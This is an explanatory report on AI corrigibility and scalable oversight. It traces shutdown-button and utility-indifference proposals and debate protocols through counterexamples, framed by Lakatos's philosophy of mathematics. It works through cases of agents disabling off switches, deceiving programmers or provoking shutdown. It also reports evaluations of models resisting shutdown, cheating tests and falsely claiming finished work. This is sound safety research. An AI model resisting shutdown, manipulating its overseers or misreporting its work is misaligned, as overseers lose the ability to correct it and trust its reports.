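# How counterexamples shaped proposals for correctable and supervised AI

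## What corrigibility and oversight schemes try to do

An AI system is corrigible if it tolerates or assists its developers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. Scalable oversight means methods for judging AI work that is too hard for an unaided person to judge. Researchers have pursued both mostly by proposing a scheme, looking for a case in which it fails, and revising it. An exchange on the forum LessWrong is typical. In *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posting as So8res (2014), tidied up a commenter's formula for an agent that would accept shutdown and asked whether anyone could find flaws in it. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute described a bargain that would cheat the agent. Even after somebody had pressed the shutdown button, the agent would give up something of value for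 a larger reward that was due only if nobody had pressed it. Soares worked through the case under a more careful definition and conceded: "Yep, it's blackmailable. Nice catch."

Armstrong's bargain is a counterexample, meaning a described or observed case in which following a proposal as stated produces the result its author wanted to prevent. It takes a little decision theory to see why anyone would need such a formula and why a strange bargain would count against it.

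### Agents, utility and the off switch

An agent is anything that chooses among actions. A utility function gives a number to each way things could turn out, with higher numbers for the outcomes that the agent ranks higher. The agent rarely knows which outcome an action will bring, so the theory weights each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility:

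E[U; a] = Σₒ p(o; a) · U(a, o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, and p(o; a) is the probability the agent assigns to *o* if it takes *a*. An expected-utility maximiser takes the action with the largest sum. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), the paper announced in the LessWrong post, assumed agents of this kind. Words such as "prefer" and "want" need not imply a mind. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) says that doubtful readers can take them to mean that the system acts as if it wanted something.

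Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, used a chess robot to explain why an AI might disable its off switch. Suppose the robot's utility is the number of games it wins. It will win 100 games if it keeps running and none if someone switches it off first, and it estimates a one in ten chance of being switched off. Leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. If the robot can disable the switch by giving up two wins, it is certain to win 98 games, so a utility maximiser would disable it. It would do so for any loss of fewer than ten wins, even though its utility function doesn't mention survival or switches.

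The same reasoning applies to goals other than winning at chess. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Roboticists asked about safety often answer that they can always unplug the machine. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) argues that a chess-playing robot can't win games without power, so preventing people from unplugging it becomes a subgoal. Omohundro allowed exceptions, such as the "perverse" goal of turning oneself off, but thought them irrelevant to most real systems.

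Philosophers dispute the inference. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that an agent with randomly drawn desires is no more likely than not to choose what promotes its own survival. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have further goals, such as respect for human preferences, that weigh against preserving itself. The arithmetic is compatible with Thorstad's objection. If the robot counted defying its operators as a loss equivalent to fifty games, disabling the switch would be worth 48 and the robot would leave it alone.

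### Why people want each property

The case for corrigibility begins with the expectation that developers will make mistakes. Soares and colleagues argued that as goals grow more complex, programmers become less likely to specify them perfectly on the first try. With ordinary software this hardly matters, because someone can stop the program and edit it. Thornley says the same is true of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. It doesn't know that people could shut it down and has no way to prevent them, so whether it stops depends only on what people want. He contrasts it with an imaginary agent, "Robot", that knows about its off switch and can disable it. Whether Robot stops also depends on its own goals, which may be what needs correcting.

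Soares and colleagues asked at least four things of a corrigible system. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it builds new subsystems or modifies itself. Much of the formal work has dealt with the narrower shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when told to, neither prevents nor causes the order, and is otherwise competent. Each of these conditions is a desideratum, meaning that a proposal has to satisfy it. Without the competence condition, a machine that did nothing would qualify. Thornley gives a practical reason for requiring competence as well. If nobody can build useful agents that shut down when told to, developers may build useful agents that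 don't.

A shutdown button is of little use to people who cannot tell that something is wrong. This inability also causes problems during training, because developers shape a system by rewarding the outputs that people judge to be good, and poor judgments produce a poor training signal.

Dario Amodei and colleagues described an early form of the difficulty of supervising AI in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), using a robot that cleans offices. Its owner cares about roughly how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Such an inspection takes too long to repeat for every training example, so the trainers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that sweeps the mess under a rug does well by that measure. Amodei and colleagues considered remedies that would save inspection time. For instance, a robot might receive a thorough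 evaluation on only a small fraction of its attempts and learn which quick checks predict the result.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave "scalable oversight" the wider meaning it now usually has, which is supervising AI that may be better than its supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Hiring more inspectors would ease a shortage of reviewing time but wouldn't solve this problem, because a reviewer with unlimited time may still lack the skill to see what is wrong. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, cover both shortages in one definition, which requires accurate feedback during training even though the human judges have limited skills and time.

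In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider what happens without such feedback on tasks that have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how far several pieces of safety evidence share the same hidden assumption. Training on human approval discourages the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. The remaining errors are therefore concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them, and the finished work looks better than it is.

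### Four kinds of proposal

Researchers have put forward schemes of four different kinds, and what counts as a counterexample depends on the kind.

The 2014 formula was a utility function. Someone who proposes one specifies what the agent will maximise and claims that an agent maximising it will behave well. A critic can refute the claim by describing a choice in which the unwanted action has the highest expected utility. If the chess robot's designers try to make it accept the switch by awarding it 50 points for shutting down when someone presses the button, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95, which is still less than the 98 for disabling it. If they raise the award to 120, shutting down beats playing on, and the robot has a reason to get somebody to press the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. Soares and colleagues proved general versions of both failures.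 Anyone who accepts the set-up can check a refutation of this kind by doing the sums, without running an experiment.

A training method leaves more open, because it specifies the feedback a system receives and the learning process determines what the system ends up doing. A critic looks for behaviour that earns high reward but that the trainers didn't want, either by imagining it or by running the training and watching. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* imagines several examples. A robot whose reward depends on how much mess it sees may close its eyes, and one whose reward tracks its use of cleaning supplies may pour bleach down the drain. A method can also fail by making agents less useful. Thorstad objects on these grounds to a method that trains agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. In a small grid world where agents collect coins, a perfectly trained agent still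 picks the short run half the time, however many coins the long run offers.

Some proposals are protocols, which assign roles and set rules for reaching a verdict. In debate, the best-known example, two AI systems argue over a question, a human judge decides which is right, and the trainers reward the systems accordingly. The designers hope that honesty is the winning strategy. Critics look for a strategy that follows the rules but lets a false answer win. One such strategy uses an obfuscated argument, which is known to contain an error that neither side can feasibly locate. Buhl and colleagues explain that in the classic versions of debate, a debater who fails to point out the flaw in an opponent's case loses, so a dishonest debater can win by hiding the flaw well enough.

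The fourth kind is a theorem with assumptions. If the proof is correct, the conclusion holds in every case that meets the assumptions, so a critic has to argue that the systems people care about violate one of them. Buhl and colleagues argue that there is a limit on how often a system trained through debate gives wrong answers. They assume, among other things, that the debaters do not hold back strong strategies during training to avoid having them reinforced. If a model did hold back, the mathematics would still be correct, but it would not support the claim about the model's safety.

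Thornley uses his negative results to guide the search for a safe design. His theorems give conditions under which agents will try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button, so any safe design must violate at least one of those conditions. He proposes to consider each condition in turn, asking whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it and whether the violation would help keep the agent under control. On a first look, he found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes.

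A single scheme can belong to several kinds. Debate is a protocol, its verdicts can supply the reward in a training method, and there are theorems about how well it works under perfect play. A counterexample may affect only some of these. The early theorems concern debaters with unlimited computing power, who could find any hidden flaw, so obfuscated arguments don't refute the theorems, but they do undermine debate between debaters with realistic limits.

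### From imagined cases to tests

Most of the early counterexamples were imagined, because there were no systems to test. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, began with a person holding a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI's obvious countermove is to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Five years later, Soares and colleagues noted that autonomous systems at or above human general intelligence did not yet exist, and argued for understanding correction before anyone built systems able to resist it. They used a shutdown button as a toy model small enough to reason about exactly, and did not expect to put literal buttons on real machines.

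Their standard of success also gave far-fetched cases unusual weight. One obvious proposal was to add penalties for deception to an agent's utility function. Soares and colleagues answered that the agent would still have a reason to search for ways to influence its programmers that didn't count as deception, and they regarded the search itself as a design fault, even if it found nothing. They wrote that someone whose toaster design burns bread should not respond by adding a refrigerating element. A contrived bargain is enough to defeat a proposal by that standard, because it exposes an incentive that was supposed to be absent. It does not show how often systems produced by actual training would have that incentive, which researchers could not study until they had such systems to examine.

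Oversight researchers also lacked suitable systems to study. Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022 that experiments were difficult because no system yet broadly exceeded human abilities. They adopted a workaround called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. Experimenters pick a task on which a model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and then experts judge the results or the experimenters check them against an existing answer key. In the first trial, participants answered difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable assistant. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they had unaided. The trial was tiny, with 100 questions for each of two tasks. Results came from four participants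 per task, after the experimenters excluded one from each who did far better unaided than the others. The trial showed that such experiments were possible, but gave little evidence about whether any method would work with a much stronger model.

Some current systems show some of the feared behaviour, and researchers test them for it. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded tasks in 63,000 trials on seven current models. No model complied in every scenario, and the highest rate of non-compliance for any model on one set of tasks was 11.7%. There are also real examples of poor supervision. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that on impossible coding tasks Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Remedies have been slower to appear in practice,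 and according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

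## How Lakatos described answers to a counterexample

Someone who learns of a flaw in a safety scheme has to decide what to do with the scheme, and mathematicians have long faced a similar choice when somebody finds an exception to a theorem. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963) began a four-part study of how mathematicians respond. The study became the core of a book in 1976, two years after his death. He wrote it as a conversation in an imaginary classroom. The pupils are named after Greek letters and defend positions that real mathematicians had held, and the footnotes give the history.

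### Euler's formula and Cauchy's proof

The class is discussing polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces and straight edges. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed a relation between the numbers of vertices (corners), edges and faces:

V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Prisms and pyramids pass the same test. The teacher then presents a proof that Augustin-Louis Cauchy devised in 1811:

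1. Imagine that the solid is hollow and its surface is thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on the blackboard. The edges may bend, but only the number of faces has changed, so Euler's formula holds for the solid if V − E + F = 1 for the flat network. For the cube, 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every region is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. The cube's five remaining squares need five diagonals, and 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
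3. Take the triangles away one at a time. Removing a triangle takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face. Neither changes the total. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the network had a total of 1 all along.

Many nineteenth-century mathematicians thought this settled the matter. The pupils point out that each step rests on an assumption, or lemma: that the surface of any polyhedron will lie flat once a face is removed, that every diagonal creates a new face, and that triangles can be removed in only two ways. Lakatos valued the proof because it split one claim into several, which gave critics more places to look for mistakes.

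Gamma challenges the third step by removing a triangle from the middle of the cube's network. This removes a face but no edge or vertex, so the total falls to 0. The step is false as stated, although the cube still satisfies Euler's formula. Lakatos calls this a local counterexample because it refutes a step in the argument for a claim, whereas a global counterexample refutes the claim itself.

The teacher tries to repair the step by removing only triangles on the boundary. Gamma finds an order in which removing the eighth triangle also removes two edges but no vertex, leaving two separate triangles and a total of 2. The teacher then claims only that some suitable order exists. According to Lakatos, the first proof that such an order always exists for solids that pass the first step dates from 1941.

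The global counterexamples are solids:

- A cube with a smaller cubical hollow inside it has two complete sets of vertices, edges and faces, so 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Simon Lhuilier published this case in 1812–13 after seeing crystals enclosed in other crystals.
- Two tetrahedra (pyramids with four triangular faces) joined at a vertex have 7 − 12 + 8 = 3.
- A square picture frame with mitred corners consists of four lengths, each showing four faces. Its count is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

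All three also violate the first lemma. The frame, for example, would inflate into a ring instead of a ball, and its surface won't lie flat after one face is removed.

### Responses to the counterexamples

Gamma advises surrender, which means giving up the conjecture and trying something new. The teacher agrees that the original claim is false but wants to keep the proof, because it may still establish something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes this as a departure from Karl Popper, whose philosophy of science Lakatos otherwise drew on. Popper thought a refuted conjecture should be abandoned, whereas in Lakatos's history something close to the refuted claim often survives.

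Delta defends the formula by monster-barring, which means redefining a claim's terms so that a counterexample no longer counts. "It is a monster, a pathological case, not a counterexample," he says of the hollow cube. He defines a polyhedron as a surface, which makes the hollow cube two polyhedra. The joined tetrahedra form a single surface, so he adds that it must be possible to travel between any two faces without passing through a vertex. The picture frame meets that condition too, so he also requires that every point in space lie on a plane that cuts the solid in a single polygon. No plane through a point in the frame's opening does so. Alpha mockingly proposes to define a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, which would make the formula irrefutable but uninformative.

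Beta accepts that the odd solids are polyhedra and restricts the claim to cases he thinks are safe, a method Lakatos calls exception-barring. He first limits it to polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. When the teacher mentions the joined tetrahedra, Beta also excludes "multiple structure". Lhuilier and his editor, Joseph Gergonne, had likewise believed that their list of exceptions was complete, but it omitted the joined tetrahedra, which Johann Hessel noticed twenty years later.

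Beta then retreats to convex polyhedra, those with no dents or holes. This is safer, but it excludes too many shapes that satisfy the formula. An L-shaped block, for example, isn't convex, but 12 − 18 + 8 = 2. Lakatos also objects that someone can restrict the formula this way without looking at the proof, and so without learning why the formula holds for the polyhedra that remain.

Monster-adjustment reinterprets the counterexample as an example. Johannes Kepler's "urchin" is a spiky solid with 12 star-shaped faces, 30 edges and 12 vertices, which gives −6. Rho sees 60 triangular faces, 90 edges and 32 vertices, which gives 2. Both descriptions are consistent, but Rho accepts only the one that suits the formula. In 1863 Ludwig Matthiessen did something similar with the "crested cube", a small cube standing in the middle of a larger cube's face. Its count is 16 − 24 + 11 = 3, because the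 exposed part of the larger cube's top is a single ring-shaped face. Matthiessen maintained that the ring contained hidden edges. Two of them divide it into two faces, which changes the count to 16 − 26 + 12 = 2.

Aberdein (2019), in *Mathematical Monsters*, accepts reinterpreting a supposed counterexample when it comes from a misreading. He argues that when the counterexample points to a deeper problem with the conjecture, reinterpretation only delays discovering that problem.

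### Lemma incorporation and new concepts

The teacher's own method, lemma incorporation, is to find the assumption that the counterexample violates and add it to the claim as a condition. The picture frame violates the assumption that a polyhedron's surface can be stretched flat once a face is removed. The teacher therefore calls polyhedra that meet this condition "simple" and claims Euler's formula only for them.

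The crested cube is simple, so it refutes the new version. This time the second step fails, because one line across a ring-shaped face doesn't cut it in two. Beta suggests restricting the claim to polyhedra with triangular faces, which would avoid the problem but also exclude the ordinary cube. The teacher instead requires exactly what the step needs, that every diagonal cut its face into two pieces, and calls such faces "simply connected". The improved theorem is that simple polyhedra with simply connected faces satisfy V − E + F = 2.

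The philosopher Gregory Currie sets out the change in logical notation. The original conjecture has the form

∀x (Px → Qx)

where Px means that x is a polyhedron and Qx that Euler's formula holds for it. After lemma incorporation it becomes

∀x (P′x → Qx)

where P′x means that x satisfies all the premises of the proof. The theorem now claims as much as the argument supports.

This works only if people have found all the premises. Gamma produces a cylinder, which has no vertices, two circular edges and three faces (the top, the bottom and the curved side), so 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. The cylinder seems to satisfy both conditions. Its surface lies flat once the bottom is removed, and its faces have no diagonals, so no diagonal fails to cut a face in two. Alpha, until now the keenest critic of the formula, protests that no serious mathematician would call a cylinder a polyhedron. When pressed, he says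 that everyone had tacitly assumed that faces have diagonals.

Lakatos calls such an assumption a hidden lemma. His rule is to state it and add it to the theorem as a condition, not to dismiss the counterexample as a "monster". The list of conditions may never be complete, and the student Alpha complains that the theorems will grow longer and clumsier without end.

The method also produces concepts that nobody had a reason to define beforehand, such as "simple" and "simply connected". A better-known example comes from the theory of functions, where Cauchy argued in 1821 that the sum of a convergent series of continuous functions is continuous. Niels Henrik Abel knew of such series whose sums jump. The functions x, x², x³ and so on show how this can happen. Each has an unbroken graph between 0 and 1, but as the power grows, the values approach 0 everywhere except at x = 1, where they stay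 at 1.

In 1847 Philipp Seidel examined Cauchy's proof and found the missing condition, now called uniform convergence. It requires that for any margin of error, there is a single stage after which the approximation is within that margin at every point. Lakatos credits Seidel with first stating the rule that people should respond to a counterexample by re-examining the proof.

Lakatos preferred lemma incorporation because it connects criticism of a claim with an explanation of why the claim is true. Convexity plays no part in Cauchy's argument, whereas being simple is just what the first step requires. Knowing where an argument breaks can also lead to a more general result. For a connected solid with t separate tunnels and r faces that each have a single hole, geometers arrived at a formula that in straightforward cases amounts to

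V − E + F = 2 − 2t + r

The picture frame has one tunnel and no ring-shaped faces, which gives 0. The crested cube has one ring-shaped face and no tunnel, which gives 3. Both are now ordinary instances instead of exceptions.

The formula also shows a limit of lemma incorporation, which is that a condition taken from a proof is enough to make the conclusion true, but the conclusion may also hold where the condition fails. For example, a cube with a square hole drilled straight through it violates both of the teacher's conditions. But the effects of its one tunnel and two ring-shaped faces cancel, so 16 vertices − 24 edges + 10 faces still equals 2.

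Lakatos was less strict than the teacher's criticisms suggest. He saw nothing wrong with starting in a safe domain, proving the claim there and then checking which restrictions the proof used. Near the end he lets a pupil named Pi defend monster-barring. Pi says that early geometers never had tunnels or cavities in mind and that Adrien-Marie Legendre's definition admitted such solids by accident. In Pi's view, Delta was protecting what people had always meant by "polyhedron", and his critics had stretched the word. Whether a redefinition is an evasion therefore depends on what the original claim was meant to cover.

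### What critics say

The philosopher David Corfield accepts that mathematicians revise their concepts by arguing with each other, but doubts that proof and refutation alone explains how. *Argumentation and the Mathematical Process* says that this method accounts only for changes to a concept's definition and leaves out more fundamental ways in which theories develop. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (Corfield, 2009) gives the example of online discussions among mathematicians about how to generalise the notion of a smooth space. He thinks that describing these as rounds of proof and refutation would not do them justice. He also points to Henri Poincaré, who in his view developed algebraic topology to supply tools for other parts of mathematics, not to settle particular conjectures, so a field can progress without a counterexample to prompt it.

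Aberdein repeats Corfield's complaint that Lakatos took liberties with the historical record, even in the dialogue's footnotes. In one of them, Lakatos concedes that Pi's account is historically false, since Kepler had studied star-shaped polyhedra long before Euler, and calls it correct only as a "rational" history. The dialogue is therefore better evidence that these responses exist than of how often, or in what order, mathematicians chose them.

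A sociologist asked why mathematicians choose one response over another. In 1978 David Bloor, in *Polyhedra and the Abominations of Leviticus*, combined Lakatos's account with the anthropologist Mary Douglas's theory of how societies treat things that fit none of their categories. Douglas classified societies by the strength of the boundary between members and outsiders, which she called group, and by the strength of their internal ranks and roles, which she called grid. Bloor predicted a style of mathematics for each combination:

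- Small, closed communities with few internal ranks bar monsters, because an anomaly threatens the whole group.
- Closed communities with many ranks adjust monsters or list exceptions, much as they find places for competing interests.
- Where ranks are strong but membership is loose, theorems and counterexamples simply coexist.
- Open, competitive communities use proofs and refutations, because they reward people for new ideas.

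Bloor used this to explain why Seidel's method appeared in the 1840s. Eighteenth-century German universities had mostly been closed corporations that chose their own professors. After Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, state officials there took over appointments and judged candidates by their publications and their reputation elsewhere. By 1840 this had produced a competitive system in which an ambitious scholar had to make discoveries.

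The evidence fits the explanation only loosely. Bloor acknowledged that Seidel worked in Munich, outside Prussia, and presented the Prussian case as an example of a type of explanation. John Worrall, one of the editors of Lakatos's book, replied in 1979 with Poincaré's remark that Charles Hermite and Joseph Bertrand had the same education and influences yet worked in very different ways. Aberdein answers that Hermite and Bertrand had different networks of collaborators, and that Douglas's later work allows individuals to react against the culture around them. This answer makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, since a mathematician who departs from the predicted style is no longer evidence against it. Bloor had already suggested that the theory might describe a community's public knowledge rather than each member's beliefs. It is still reasonable to hypothesize that the rewards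 in a field influence whether its members examine counterexamples or explain them away.

### From polyhedra to safety schemes

Lakatos wrote about mathematics, and applying his terms to AI safety research is this report's interpretation. Unless the report credits a source with the comparison, it does not describe how the researchers saw their own work.

The comparison is possible because a safety proposal, like Euler's claim, is general. The claim is that following the scheme gives the intended result in every situation the agent may meet, so a single bad result refutes it.

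The chess robot can illustrate the responses. In this version, it earns 120 points for shutting down when somebody presses its off switch. If the chance of a press is one in ten, the robot earns an expected 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 120 = 102 points by leaving the switch alone and 98 by disabling it. Suppose the designers conclude that the robot will neither resist shutdown nor try to bring it about. A robot that behaves alarmingly to make somebody press the switch is a counterexample.

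The designers could surrender and drop the idea of an award. They could bar the monster by saying that the operators freely chose to press the switch, so the robot didn't cause the shutdown. They could bar exceptions by claiming success only for short, supervised tournaments in which no robot has yet misbehaved. Or they could adjust the monster by calling the alarming behaviour a useful warning that was followed by a prompt and successful shutdown.

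Using lemma incorporation, the builders would re-examine their calculation, which assumed that the chance of a press stays at one in ten unless the robot disables the switch. The improved claim is that the award works provided that nothing else the robot does can change that chance. This claim is correct, and the builders can see from it what they would have to guarantee. Buhl and colleagues similarly make their argument conditional on the assumption that debaters don't hold back strong strategies during training.

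Designers have one more option, which is to redesign the scheme so that the counterexample no longer arises. A geometer cannot do this to a polyhedron, because filling in the picture frame produces a different solid, and the original frame still has a count of 0. But the robot's designers don't have to build the version that failed. They might let a random timer press the switch, so that the robot gains nothing from alarming behaviour. The operators could then no longer stop the robot when they saw it doing something wrong, which was the reason for having a switch. Redesign may therefore create a new counterexample when it removes the old one. Computer scientists have automated a similar cycle for writing programs, in which one procedure proposes candidates and another searches for inputs on which they fail.

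| Response | Counterpart in design work | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender | Abandon the scheme | May discard a part that worked |
| Monster-barring | Redefine "shutdown", "manipulation" or "safe" | The unwanted behaviour remains possible |
| Exception-barring | Claim safety only for situations thought to be harmless | Someone must keep the system within them, and the list may be incomplete |
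| Monster-adjustment | Reinterpret the bad result as a success | Hides faults that the case could have revealed |
| Lemma incorporation | State the violated assumption as a condition | Someone must show that real systems meet it |
| Redesign | Change the goal, training or rules | The new scheme needs a new argument and new tests |

Some of these drawbacks are more serious for a designer than for a geometer. The picture frame doesn't refute a theorem that a geometer has proved only for simple polyhedra. But when a safety argument depends on a condition, people can rely on the scheme only where the condition holds, and in the robot's case the condition fails wherever operators react to what they see. Exception-barring is also riskier for a designer because an agent's actions help determine which situations it meets. A robot that gains 120 points from an excluded situation has a reason to bring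 that situation about.

Designers also have less freedom than mathematicians to change the question. One of Lakatos's pupils, in a passage that Corfield quotes, says a rational inquirer should always be ready to replace the original problem with another. In geometry, the new problem may be more interesting than the original. But if developers need a useful machine that shuts down when told to, an elegant result about a different machine doesn't meet that need.

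A local counterexample, by contrast, can refute an argument for a design without showing that the design fails. Suppose engineers argue that a robot won't disable its off switch because it doesn't know the switch exists, and somebody shows that it does know. Their argument is wrong, but if the switch is in a locked room that the robot cannot enter or influence, the robot still can't disable it. The engineers can keep the design, but they need a better argument for it. If the robot can persuade a guard to open the door, they need to change the robot or the way the room is guarded.

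## The shutdown button and utility indifference, 2010–2015

The designers of the chess robot had trouble choosing a reward for shutting down. At 50 points the robot would disable the switch, and at 120 it would try to get somebody to press it. Stuart Armstrong had proposed a general way to balance these incentives in 2010, called utility indifference, which adjusts an agent's goal so that the agent expects the same value whether or not somebody presses its shutdown button. Over the next five years Armstrong and others found faults in several versions of the idea, and much of the argument took place in public.

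### Armstrong's detonator

In Armstrong's scenario, a guard with a detonator watches an AI whose motives nobody fully understands. The guard wants the AI to ignore the explosives. Giving destruction exactly the same utility as a successful defection would achieve this, but anyone who could calculate the utility of defection could set it to zero and wouldn't need a detonator. Armstrong wanted a correction that would work even if nobody understood the AI's goal.

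He placed a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, between the detonator and the explosives. If X = 1 the explosives go off, and if X = 0 they fail. The guard arranges for X = 1 to be almost certain. The AI's new utility function, v, matches its old one, u, except in worlds where X = 1. There it becomes

v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

E is a set of possible worlds with the same history up to the random event. U(E₁) is the utility the AI would expect, under its old goal, if the explosives went off after that history, and U(E₀) is what it would expect if they failed. Suppose that after some history the AI expects a utility of 80 if it survives and 0 if it is destroyed. The correction then adds 80 to the worlds in which the explosives destroy the AI. After a history in which surviving is worth 30, the correction adds 30.

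The AI therefore gains nothing by disarming the explosives. It knows that they will almost certainly work, but it behaves as if they were sure to fail. Armstrong did not expect this to prevent a defection. In a LessWrong discussion, *Utility indifference 2010 by FHI researcher*, he explained that the guard would be low on the AI's list of targets and so might have time to react. The explosives would also stop working as a threat, so anyone who wanted a deterrent would need a second set to which the AI was not indifferent.

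In another discussion, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a critic thought that an indifferent agent could profit from a lottery. Suppose a ticket has a 1% chance of gaining 99 and otherwise loses 1. Its expected value is 0.01 × 99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0, so playing is no better than not playing. The agent buys a ticket and arranges its own death if it loses. It then survives only if it wins, so survival is worth 99. If the correction makes death equally valuable, the agent expects 99 whether it wins or loses.

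Armstrong replied that the correction compares only worlds with the same history up to X. By the time X happens, the ticket has already lost, so the correction gives losing and dying the same value as losing and surviving, which is −1. The critic reread the definition and agreed. The condition about shared histories had been in Armstrong's formula from the start, so he was not changing it to exclude the counterexample.

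Another commenter thought it would be hard to make the AI extend the mechanism to the successors and siblings it built, a worry that a theorem later confirmed. At the time, Armstrong expected indifference to carry over, and asked why an AI would want its siblings to care about something it didn't care about itself. He was more cautious in his report, where he warned that an AI might drop its indifference if, for example, another agent swore to blow up indifferent AIs.

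### A model with three steps

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the paper *Corrigibility* in a blog post, *New paper*, on 18 October 2014. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote it with Armstrong. The British computer scientist Robert Miles had suggested the name "corrigibility" that May.

Soares and colleagues reduced the shutdown problem to three steps. First the agent takes an action, a₁. Then the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes o, which includes whether they pressed it. Finally the agent takes a second action, a₂.

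The programmers start with two utility functions. U_N, for normal operation, is their first attempt to write down what they want, and it may contain mistakes. U_S rewards a safe shutdown. Soares and colleagues assumed that the programmers already had a suitable U_S, though they called this unrealistic. Their task was to combine the two into a single function, U, that satisfied five desiderata:

1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
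2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it maximises U_N.

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose that running on is worth 10, shutting down is worth s, and the chance of a press is 0.5. The agent can deceive its programmers at a cost of 1, which cuts the chance of a press to 0.1. Its options are then worth:

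- Honesty: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × s = 5 + 0.5s
- Deception: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × s = 8.1 + 0.1s

The agent deceives them if s is less than 7.75. Theorem 1 generalises this result. Whenever the agent can pay a cost to make a press less likely, there is a value of shutdown below which it will do so. The proof gives a threshold:

ζ = v − qχ/δ

Here v is the value of continuing to run after the manipulation, q is the chance that nobody presses the button if the agent is honest, χ is the value the agent loses by manipulating, and δ is how much the manipulation raises the chance that nobody presses the button. In the example, 9 − (0.5 × 1)/0.4 = 7.75.

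Theorem 2 covers the opposite mistake. Suppose the agent can raise the chance of a button press to 0.9 by behaving alarmingly, with the same loss of utility. The expected utility is then 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × s = 0.9 + 0.9s, which is higher than for honesty if s is more than 10.25. Soares and colleagues considered this failure potentially very dangerous, because an agent that couldn't reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to persuade the programmers to press it.

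Any value of s between 7.75 and 10.25 avoids both problems. This safe range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025 if each manipulation reduces utility by 0.1 instead of 1, and s has to be almost exactly 10 if the reduction is close to zero.

Programmers can find that number in a toy problem, but in practice they won't know in advance how much continuing to run will be worth. The value also changes. In the paper's example, an agent that wins the lottery has more to lose by shutting down.

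*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, which explains the paper through gambling, illustrates this with a covered coin. A casino puts $100 in a blue box if the coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails. The player gets the blue box, or a red box containing $50 if somebody presses a button. Both boxes have an expected value of $50, so at first the player doesn't care about the button. Then the casino uncovers the coin. The player will press the button if the coin shows tails and try to stop anyone from pressing it if the coin shows heads.

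### How indifference closes both gaps

Soares and colleagues adapted Armstrong's correction so that it depended on the agent's first action:

- If nobody presses the button, U = U_N.
- If somebody presses it, U = U_S + f(a₁), where f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The vertical bar means "given". The first term of f adds the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down.

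Suppose U_S assigns 4 to shutting down in the earlier example. If the agent is honest, the correction is 10 − 4 = 6, which raises the value of shutdown to 10. If it deceives the programmers, continuing to run is worth only 9, so the correction is 9 − 4 = 5 and shutdown is worth 9 too. Honesty is therefore worth 10 and deception 9, however much deception changes the chance that the button is pressed. Behaving alarmingly is also worth 9. The correction removes both incentives to manipulate, and the programmers don't need to know in advance what continuing to run would be worth.

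The agent also shuts down when somebody presses the button. The correction depends only on the first action, so it is already fixed when the agent chooses its second action, and after a press the agent can do better only by increasing U_S. Before the second action, it acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser that believes nobody will press the button. In a longer problem, the programmers would need a separate correction for every partial history, so that the compensation reflected new information such as the uncovered coin.

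At the same conference, Armstrong (2015) used indifference for a related purpose in *Motivated Value Selection*. An agent that learns its values from people may manipulate the process, because the values it would learn conflict with those it already has. The paper presented an indifferent agent that has no incentive to do this. Indifference did worse on another requirement of the shutdown problem, that the agent keep itself and its subagents under control.

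### How indifference fails

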